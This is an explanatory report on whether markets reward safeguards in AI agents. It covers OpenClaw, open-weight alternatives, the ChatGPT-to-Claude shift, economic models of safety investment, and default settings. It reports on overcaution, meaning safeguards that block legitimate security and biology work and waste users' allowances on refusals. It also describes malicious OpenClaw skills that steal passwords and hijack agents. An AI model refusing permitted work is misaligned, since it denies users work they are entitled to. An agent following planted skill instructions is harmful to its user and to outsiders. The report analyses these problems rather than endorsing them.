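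Anthropic loosened a different safeguard in its next model, Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 still passes suspected cybersecurity risks to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 did.

### OpenClaw and the protections its users gave up

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Its developer launched it as Clawdbot in November 2025 and renamed it in January after a trademark complaint from Anthropic. According to the security company Securonix, OpenClaw had more than 145,000 GitHub stars by February 2, 2026, and more than 200,000 two weeks later. Stars are public bookmarks, so they show interest but not necessarily use. Sentra, another security company, put the number of users at over 300,000 within two months of the launch. In the Singapore Consensus, a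 statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call OpenClaw and its offshoots the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

These users gave up much of the protection that commercial agents provide. OpenClaw runs with all the permissions of the person logged in, so a mistake can affect anything that person can access. It can run commands, change files and control a browser. It also stores passwords and access keys for other services in plain text files, which any malicious program on the computer could read.

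OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, were another danger because anyone could publish one. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that between January 27 and February 1, researchers found more than 230 malicious skills posing as tools such as cryptocurrency trading systems. Later estimates of the malicious share vary. CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) gives about one in twelve, while Clawspiral's *OpenClaw Security Crisis Deepens* (2026) gives one in five.

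Many users also left their agents reachable from the public internet. The research company Censys counted more than 21,000 such installations by the end of January, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Later counts range from about 63,000 to 135,000. Clawspiral says more than 135,000 installations required no login, though being reachable doesn't mean an installation had been broken into.

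The protections missing from OpenClaw would mainly have served its users. People should have the most incentive to accept constraints that protect themselves, so OpenClaw's popularity suggests that incentives alone don't reliably predict demand. Some users may have understood the risk and accepted it in exchange for an agent that could manage their whole digital life. Others probably did not know that an add-on could steal their passwords. Outsiders were at risk too, since an attacker who controls a person's agent can send messages in that person's name. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious skills, warns that a hijacked agent could run large-scale manipulation on social media.

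OpenClaw's growth doesn't prove that people wanted fewer limits, because the agent was also free, worked inside apps they already used, and remembered earlier conversations. Someone would have to offer users the same agent in a sandbox to find out whether they wanted the lack of limits or only tolerated it. OpenClaw is also only the software around a model. A user who connects it to a commercial model avoids permission prompts, but the model can still refuse requests.

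### What it costs to leave for an open model

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Users can retrain it to remove its refusals, and no provider can later restrict their access. Customers frustrated by a provider's limits can therefore switch to an open-weight model, even if every commercial provider adopts the same limits.

Users who leave a closed model for an open-weight one mainly lose quality. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability tested. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

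The cybersecurity gap matters most here because security researchers are among the users whom safeguards obstruct most. Researchers whose requests keep getting blocked already lack full use of the leading model, so they would lose less by switching to an open model than the size of the gap suggests. If the provider sends blocked requests to an older model, the open model only has to beat that one, and if the provider refuses them outright, almost any capable model is an improvement. The overall gap is a better guide for users whose work rarely triggers a safeguard, but safeguards give them little reason to leave.

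*There is minimal downside to switching to open models* (Marble, 2026) explains a developer's decision to stop relying on Anthropic and OpenAI after Claude began to introduce identity checks and new safeguards that Marble disliked. However, Marble would not trust most companies that host open models with clients' confidential data, and running a model privately is some combination of expensive, complicated and slow. Marble expected to be less productive at first but thought this bearable because open models were only a few months behind. Someone without the skill to set up a model would find the move much harder.

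If the quality gap narrows, the strict provider will lose customers like the programmer with two subscriptions, who cancelled the stricter agent when its quality advantage halved.

### From ChatGPT to Claude

The largest measured movement of users in 2026 was toward Anthropic, the company with the stricter reputation. At the end of February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon instead. On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Lee works at Sensor Tower, which sells estimates of app use.

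The percentage compares one day's uninstalls with the previous day's. If 10,000 people had removed the app on Friday, 39,500 would have removed it on Saturday. The percentage doesn't measure the share of ChatGPT's users who left, and Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls needed to work that out. Removing the app also doesn't cancel a subscription or stop someone from using the website. From Saturday to Tuesday, daily uninstalls averaged three times the previous month's level.

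ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% lower than a week earlier. Use probably drops every weekend, which would account for most of the fall. Meanwhile, Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store, and on March 2 it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

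ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and still 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). ChatGPT had more users in 2026 than in 2025, so uninstalls would have risen somewhat even without a boycott.

Claude's gains lasted much longer than the news. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that Claude's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April and 16.6% in July, then fell to 14.4% in August. Downloads fell much further, to 57% below their March high, so most of the people drawn in by the episode had arrived by the summer and many had stayed.

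Despite these gains, Claude's users remained a small share of American adults. A nationally representative survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found that 3.0% had used Claude in the past week in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. The first round came after the boycott began, so it can't serve as a baseline. Each round included only about 50 to 90 Claude users, and the rise is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing ten services at once.

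Much of Claude's growth came from people who added it as a second app instead of replacing their first. Apptopia concluded in June that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT, because the share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT had gone up. ChatGPT's share of app use had also started falling long before the boycott. It dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, and to 38.7% in March.

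Claude benefited from advertising as well as from the Pentagon dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, notes that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. The advertisements took Claude into the top ten before the boycott. OpenAI also said that its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so the two companies' stated limits were closer than the boycott implied.

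The people who moved to Claude rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon, a refusal that did not restrict their own work. Their move is good evidence that some consumers care about harm to strangers and will change apps over it, but weak evidence that they would accept a blocked biology question or a failed overnight task for the same reason. Weeks later, developers were complaining on GitHub about Anthropic's limits on their own requests.

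### Price, quality and politics as rival explanations

Users often cite price when explaining why they switched. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collected complaints from developers who were giving up Claude or the coding tool Cursor in August, several of them for OpenAI's Codex or the Chinese company DeepSeek. They mostly blamed usage limits, prices and unannounced changes of model. Refusals also came up, partly as a money complaint, with one user saying that a weaker model had used up a paid allowance on refusals and lectures. Complaints on a website devoted to AI's failings are not a fair sample of users' views, though the site has no obvious reason to play down refusals.

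The late-2025 survey asked paying customers what they would do if their subscription price rose by 25%. Fourteen of the 69 ChatGPT subscribers (20.3%) and four of the 18 Claude subscribers said they would switch to a competitor. People often say they will leave and then stay, but these answers suggest that an ordinary price rise could lead as many customers to switch as a change in content policy. Competitors can also easily copy a price advantage. In October 2026, Anthropic gave its heavier subscribers a monthly credit for use in their own software, and OpenAI matched the offer within weeks.

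Quality can outweigh safeguards that users dislike. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, wrote when Fable 5 came out that it beat almost every other public model by a considerable margin. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised it as a major advance but conceded that its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy". A customer who agrees with Karpathy may stay until a rival offers a model as good, and then leave over the same safeguards.

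Politics can draw users toward a safety-constrained provider or away from one. It drew people to Claude in March, but some users may choose Grok or an open model because they object in principle to a company deciding what they may ask. Marble's refusal to show identification was also partly a matter of principle. Fewer classifier mistakes would not be enough to bring such users back.

To isolate the effect of permissiveness, a study would have to hold the model and the price constant and change only the limits. Anthropic came close to this in August 2026, when it sharply reduced Fable 5's biology fallbacks. If biologists' use of Claude then rose relative to that of chemists, whose safeguards had not changed, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much use the old limit had prevented. Anthropic's own records would not show the whole effect, because a biologist who kept paying for Claude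 but took every toxicology question to Kimi would look like a loyal customer both before and after the change.

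## When business and government customers pay for safety

Companies often want agents to have limits that their employees would rather do without, because the company bears most of the consequences when an agent leaks customers' files, shuts down a system or gives the public embarrassing advice.

A company also experiences accidents that most of its employees never will. Suppose 500 programmers' agents together cause one accident a year that costs their employer $2 million. Each programmer's agent would cause one every 500 years on average, so hardly any programmers will see a reason for a safeguard. If a safeguard prevents 80% of these accidents, it saves the company an average of $1.6 million a year, or $3,200 per programmer. At $60 an hour, that would justify spending up to 53 hours of each programmer's time on it per year.

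The company pays for those hours too, so it wants no more friction than the protection is worth. It also gains little from limits that protect people outside the company, unless they can sue, complain in public or take their business elsewhere.

### How deployers' demand reaches the provider

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. The provider loses nothing directly, since it doesn't fully control how the agencies train and use the model.

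The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each deployer negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers by deciding how much to produce.

Deployers expect a safer model to save them money in the last two steps, so they will pay more for it in the second. The provider takes this into account in the first step, so it can profit from preventing accidents even if it never pays for one.

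Tsoy describes a deployer's cost of serving one customer as

*c* = *a* + *b* ÷ *n*^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is what accidents add at the lowest level of safety training, *n* is the amount of training data, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. The deployer's own data count in full toward *n*. The provider's data count for less because they are less relevant to the deployer's work.

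Take ten travel agencies, with invented figures. A booking costs $20 with a perfect model, accidents add up to $1, and β is 1, so doubling the training halves the accident cost. Training data come in batches at $1,000 each. Every extra dollar of cost per booking lowers an agency's yearly profit by $10 million. Leaving the provider's contribution aside for now, an agency faces these choices:

| Batches of training data | Cost per booking | Profit lost to accidents | Cost of training | Total |
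|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.00 | $10,000,000 | $1,000 | $10,001,000 |
| 10 | $20.10 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,010,000 |
| 50 | $20.02 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 100 | $20.01 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 200 | $20.005 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

The agency does best with 100 batches, the point after which another $1,000 batch prevents less than $1,000 of losses. In general, the best number of batches is (β × *b* × *A* ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β)), where *A* is the profit lost for each dollar of extra cost and λ is the price of a batch.

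### Why competition makes deployers invest more

When one agency's costs rise, some of its customers go to its rivals. Suppose the ten agencies' services are moderately similar, at 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. If one agency's costs rise by a dollar per booking, it loses $10 million and its rivals gain $7.5 million. The industry loses only $2.5 million, so agencies that coordinated to maximize their joint profit would buy just 50 batches each. Competition doubles their investment because each agency is also trying to keep customers from switching to its rivals.

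The extra training is wasteful only from the industry's point of view. If customers' gains from cheaper bookings count as well, the best amount is about 97 batches, close to what competition produces.

That figure leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers. Tsoy includes it in an appendix and finds that it can raise or lower the best amount. Safer models do less harm per booking, but they also make bookings cheaper, so people buy more of them, and each booking carries some risk that training can't remove.

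Adding competitors doesn't always increase investment. Each new agency lowers the others' profits, so each gains less from preventing accidents and buys less training of its own.

### Why the provider may invest too little

In the fee negotiation, the provider gets a share of what each deployer gains from using its model. Suppose it gets half, the agencies pay a flat subscription, and the provider and the agencies pay the same price per batch of data. The provider's data suit the agencies' work less well than their own data do, so it takes 25 of the provider's batches to match five of theirs, and 6.25 to match 2.5.

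If the provider went from 6.25 batches to 25, it would spend $18,750 more. Each of the ten agencies could then buy 2.5 fewer batches, saving $25,000 in total. The investment would be worthwhile for the group, but the provider would recover only $12,500 in higher fees, so it stops at 6.25. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay the difference, but each negotiates separately.

In this example, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the final product less safe, because every agency tops up the training to the equivalent of 100 batches. When deployers add no training of their own, any shortfall in the provider's training makes the product less safe. Most companies that buy a coding agent probably can't retrain the model inside it, so this second case may be closer to the market for agents.

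If the agencies paid by the token, the small unit of text by which many providers bill, the provider would buy only about four batches. Usage fees raise the cost of each booking, so it becomes more expensive for an agency to pass on a share of its gains.

Tsoy also considers rival providers. If switching is difficult, deployers can use the threat of it to lower fees, but safety investment doesn't change. If switching were effortless, providers would undercut each other until none made a profit. Switching is nearly effortless for a programmer who can open a rival agent in the same folder, but much harder for a company that has built its systems around one provider.

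### What minimum standards do in Tsoy's model

A rule that requires less safety than deployers would choose anyway has no effect. If the law required at least 80 batches, the ten agencies would stay at 100. A minimum of 150 would cut accident losses by a third, but after paying for the extra training, each agency would be about $17,000 worse off. A much stricter rule could lead deployers to stop using the model.

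Requiring a minimum amount of safety training from the provider can raise the industry's total profit. In the example, a requirement of 25 batches would produce the investment that the agencies wanted but couldn't arrange. However, the provider would lose $6,250, and a much higher requirement could drive it out of the market. Subsidizing the provider's safety training would avoid this problem, and the government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

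Moving responsibility for existing accident costs from deployers to the provider would leave everyone's investment and profit the same, because the provider would raise its fees to match. New penalties on top of existing costs would increase investment if training could prevent most accidents. If it couldn't, the penalties would mostly make the business less profitable, and investment could fall.

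Tsoy limits the analysis to smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risk. Deployers' demand would probably be a weak defense against catastrophes because, under the same formula, deployers buy less safety when they bear less of the damage. If the agencies bore only 1% of the cost of their accidents, *b* would fall from $1 to one cent and each would buy 10 batches instead of 100. A company whose agent helped someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon might bear an even smaller share of the damage.

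The other simplifying assumptions matter too, though less. They are that all deployers have the same costs, that none of them gains enough from AI to drive the others out, that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly, and that deployers know how safe the model is when they negotiate. Real buyers often can't tell how safe a model is.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak safety rule can be worse than no rule. In their simplest model, a provider and one deployer agree how to split the revenue before either invests. The provider brings the product to some level of safety, and the deployer adds to it. Revenue rises with the final level of safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution to safety, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

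Suppose the provider and deployer split the revenue equally, and revenue and costs are on the same simple scale. Each company contributes 0.25 to safety, giving the product a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator then requires the deployer's product to reach at least 0.49, the provider can stop contributing, because the deployer will supply all 0.49 itself rather than abandon a product that still earns a tiny profit.

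| | Provider contributes | Deployer contributes | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimums of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss of safety is small here, but a weaker rule would do more damage. By the same arithmetic, a minimum of 0.38 would lower the product's safety to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. The danger is greater when the provider takes a larger share.

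Regulating both companies (last row) doubles safety, and each earns more than it did without rules. An agreement alone couldn't achieve this, because once the provider had done its part, the deployer would make more money by contributing less than it had promised. A company may therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, if the rules also bind its business partners.

Minimum safety requirements don't backfire this way in Tsoy's model, partly because its deployers aim for a fixed total level of safety. They already make up for whatever the provider leaves out, so a minimum below that total changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the deployer normally adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider does. A minimum forces the deployer to fill any gap, so the provider does less.

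The timing of the deal also matters. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after training the AI, so it earns less if it has cut corners. In the other economic model, the companies settle the split beforehand, so the provider can shift work to the deployer without losing any of its share. A subscription to a finished agent is closer to Tsoy's case, while a long-term partnership signed before the next AI exists is closer to the other.

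### How scrutiny of a leading provider helps newcomers

Both of those models assume that safer products earn more money. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a market where safety makes a product less useful and customers choose the most useful product. An established provider must still meet a safety standard, because the public and regulators watch it closely and a scandal would damage its reputation. A newcomer attracts less attention, so it may face a lower standard or none.

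Each company trains a simple statistical model on data labeled with either the most useful answers or the safest ones. The two sets of answers differ, so the safety data make the established provider's model less useful to users, and some of this loss remains even with unlimited data. A newcomer with no safety standard can label all its data for usefulness, so it needs only a limited amount to catch up.

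Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how much data the newcomer needs, using an estimate of how quickly language models improve with more data. When the established provider's dataset is small, the newcomer needs about as much data. In a middle range, the newcomer's requirement grows more slowly, so that when the established provider's data increases 16-fold, the newcomer's requirement increases only about eightfold. Beyond a certain size, the newcomer's requirement stops growing.

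Entering the market is harder for a newcomer that has to meet a safety standard too. When the established provider has unlimited data, halving the gap between its standard and the newcomer's means the newcomer must collect roughly eight times as much data, and even more if the gap is already small. Rules that exempt small developers therefore help new companies compete, but they also give an advantage to products with weaker safeguards.

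How far this applies to agents depends on how much safety and usefulness conflict. The uncensored Qwen model that Yang and colleagues tested completed far more of the authorized tasks that looked risky than the standard version did, which fits the assumption that they conflict. But their add-on helped agents both complete authorized tasks and handle forbidden ones better, so at least some of the conflict comes from poor judgment that developers can correct. A newcomer also needs a great deal of money and computing power, as well as data, to train a leading model.

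The three models differ most in these assumptions:

| | Tsoy | Laufer and colleagues | Jagadeesan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How safety pays | It lowers deployers' costs | It raises revenue | It only prevents reputational damage |
| Effect of more safety on usefulness | None | Varies between versions of the model | Reduces it |
| Who competes | Deployers | Nobody | An established provider and a newcomer |
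| Effect of a weak minimum on deployers alone | None | Can reduce safety | Not studied |

A constraint that stops an agent from deleting a customer's database saves the customer money, so it fits the first row of Tsoy's column. Refusing a biologist's legitimate question fits the assumptions of Jagadeesan and colleagues much better. A provider can therefore gain corporate customers through the first safeguard and lose users to a more permissive rival through the second.

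### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic suggests that its focus on safety may attract business customers, and warns that its precautions could slow it down against less constrained rivals. The first claim is close to Tsoy's model and the second to that of Jagadeesan and colleagues. Neither claim is strong evidence of how customers behave, because companies write these filings partly to attract investors and partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disclosing risks.

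Anthropic also differs from the providers in these models because it is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company with these duties can spend more on safety than its customers will pay for. Outside shareholders would struggle to stop Anthropic from doing this, because a company run by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust with no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the board.

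This freedom is limited as long as rivals keep improving. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, AI industry commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow the development of leading models unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. In his view, the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may have judged that investors would see such costs mainly as a drawback.

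In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Most of the people at risk are not Anthropic's customers, so the company can't raise fees to recover the cost of protecting them.

### Whether safety explains Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a ChatGPT-written summary of its S-1 filing that Hetzscholdt (2026) published in *Anthropic S-1*. The summary also lists more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. It may contain mistakes, but its second-quarter figure of $11.6 billion agrees with the third-quarter growth that Mowshowitz reports.

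These figures show that a provider with a reputation for caution can sell to businesses on a very large scale, but not that businesses buy because of the caution. A company might choose Claude because it writes better code, and regard the safeguards as a bonus or a tolerable nuisance.

Changes in the growth rate are better evidence. According to the summary, Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, an increase of more than 140%. In the third quarter it reached $16.8 billion. Growth was still fast, at 45%, but the company added fewer dollars of revenue than in the previous quarter. Its reputation for safety did not obviously change during those months, so it is a poor explanation for the slowdown.

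Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slowdown mainly on the quality of its models compared with those of its rivals. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. If quality explains most of the slowdown, it probably also explains much of the earlier growth.

Another of Mowshowitz's explanations is itself a safety measure, the 30-day retention of business customers' traffic introduced with Fable 5. It probably cost Anthropic some sales, though he doesn't estimate how many. The companies that objected also cared about safety, because they wanted to protect their clients' secrets. The rule mainly protected outsiders from misuse of the model, but it created a new risk for the buyer.

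A survey asking corporate buyers to rank safety against coding quality and price would help separate these explanations, but buyers might be reluctant to rank safety last, so their purchases would be better evidence. If safety attracts business, Anthropic should do better among banks, hospitals and other companies with a lot to lose than among small software firms, after adjusting for how much coding each does. If coding quality is the main attraction, Anthropic's share should rise with the amount of coding customers do and change quickly when a rival releases a better model.

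A company that values safety might not pay the AI provider for it. It could buy the most capable agent and add its own sandbox, permission rules and monitoring. Much of its safety spending would then go to its own security staff or to other vendors. Deployers in Tsoy's model do something similar when they supplement the provider's training.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, punished Anthropic for limiting how Claude could be used. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute based on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to add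 "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused.

On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most. President Trump had already said he was directing all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Nolan. The department could have just bought from someone else instead, which is the most a dissatisfied customer can do in Tsoy's model.

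Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's action in two courts. In August, a federal district court in California largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. But on September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

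On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Anthropic also says the department skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. When Morse's article appeared on November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the September ruling stood.

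The designation can also affect sales to companies that have no objection to Anthropic's limits. It covers contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems, so a contractor that keeps Claude for other customers has to separate the two kinds of work. Dropping Claude entirely is cheaper if the separation costs more than Claude is worth to the rest of the business. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to drop it. Anthropic warns in its filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra contractual protections, whoever wins in court.

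The early commercial damage seems to have been small compared with Anthropic's growth. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, and some consumers moved to Claude because of the company's refusal. But revenue might have risen faster without the dispute. Contractors that used the full 180 days had until early September to remove Claude, so some of the lost business would have shown up only in the third quarter and may have contributed to the slowdown.

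The Pentagon had its own reasons to want reliable and secure AI. It objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

A business could have the same worry on a smaller scale. If a drug company builds its research around an agent, the provider could disrupt that work by tightening a biology safeguard overnight. The company can change its own rules when they get in the way. Business and government customers therefore have the most reason to pay for limits they control, such as a sandbox or a ban on deleting production data. They have more reason to resist limits that only the provider can change, which mostly protect outsiders.

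## How defaults shape the level of protection

Many people never change their settings, so the company that picks the defaults also picks their level of protection.

### Why people keep the default

Changing a default takes effort, because the user has to find the setting, understand it and decide whether to change it. Some users read the default as advice, assuming the company knows what suits most people. Others never notice they have a choice.

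Defaults can have a large effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites research by Madrian and Shea in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when joining was the default, compared with 50% when it was not. In an organ donation study, 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42% when it was not. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate, so the opt-in default seems to have held back many people who had no objection.

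*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the studies, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is medium-sized by the usual convention. Results varied widely. Forty-six showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option.

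Two trained raters judged what might have driven the default effect in each study. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or when people saw the preselected option as the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies made opting out difficult. Governments sometimes make it difficult, as Chile did when it stopped letting people refuse organ donation by ticking a box and required a notarized statement.

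### The dispute over publication bias

A default is one kind of nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any option. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 measured effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals tend to publish successes, so an average of published studies may be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a credible range from 0 to 0.43. That range is too wide to show whether nudges in this group have any effect on average.

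Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction assumes true effects are spread evenly around the average. Only 9% of the published effects were negative, so under that assumption many negative results must have gone unpublished. The same data could arise if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Among nudges that work in the intended direction, the corrected average is still 0.26 by the method Maier and colleagues used. That figure leaves out the failures, so it can't show that a typical nudge works, but it suggests that some do.

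Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their collection of default studies and found no sign that publication bias had inflated the result, though they advise caution because one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much. The wider debate continues, and in May 2026 Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, after correcting for publication bias.

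Defaults probably influence people, but the 27-point average is a poor forecast of their effect in AI agents. People can join a pension plan once and forget about it, whereas an agent that asks for permission gives them another reason to change the setting with every prompt. If each prompt takes five seconds and changing the setting takes five minutes, the change saves time after 60 prompts. Effort and inattention can therefore preserve a default that rarely bothers people, but not one that interrupts them all day.

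### Google's two-step verification

In 2021, Google began turning on two-step verification, its version of two-factor authentication, for users who had not asked for it. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022), written by a director of account security at Google, reports that the company had enrolled more than 150 million people by February 2022 and that compromised accounts among them fell by 50%.

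The figure may overstate the benefit. 9to5Google (2022) describes it as a comparison with unenrolled accounts, and Neowin's *Enabling 2-step verification led to a 50% decrease* reports that Google enrolled accounts that were already correctly configured. The owners of those accounts may have been more careful to begin with. Kim also doesn't report how many people later turned the feature off.

Google chose accounts that were ready for the extra step, which probably helped people accept it because they were less likely to get locked out. The step also comes up much less often than a permission prompt, since many people stay signed in on their own phones and computers. Google planned to continue the enrollments in 2022.

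### Microsoft's retreat from Vista's prompts

Windows Vista's User Account Control feature asked for approval before any change that affected the whole computer, such as installing a program or turning off the firewall. *User Account Control* (Fathi, 2008) gives Microsoft's own figures. In the first months, users saw a prompt in half of their sessions (the time between logging on and off, up to a day). People with administrator rights on home computers approved 89% of prompts. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one.

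Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, acknowledged that users found the prompts "too frequent, annoying, and confusing" and that some experts had turned them off. But the prompts had pushed software makers to stop demanding administrator rights they didn't need. The number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, and the share of sessions with a prompt fell to a third. The share of prompts that users approved then rose slightly, to 91%.

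For Windows 7, Microsoft made a quieter setting the default. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that under this setting, Windows still prompted users when a program tried to change the computer, but no longer when they changed Windows settings themselves. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reports that the company expected 29% fewer prompts.

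Before making the change, Microsoft ran a trial in which half the users of an early version had the old setting and half had the new one (DeVaan, 2009, *Update on UAC*). People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions under the old setting and 4% under the new one. The two groups had similar rates of malware infection. DeVaan doesn't give the number of participants, and if infections were rare, the trial could easily have missed a difference.

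Readers who commented on the post pointed out that, under the new default, a malicious program already running on the computer could silently turn the prompts off. They asked Microsoft to keep one prompt to guard that setting. DeVaan argued that Windows had other defenses to stop such a program from getting in.

Google kept its protective default and Microsoft weakened its own, largely because of how often each one bothered people. A protective default lasts only if users can tolerate the inconvenience. Vista also let users choose only between every prompt and none, so those annoyed by the prompts had no good alternative. Windows 7 had four settings, so someone who wanted fewer prompts could keep some protection.

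### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code's permission prompts were much like Windows Vista's, and users approved an even larger share of them. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that from August 14, new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start with automated review. It also stopped charging those customers for the computing the review uses, which removed one reason to turn it off.

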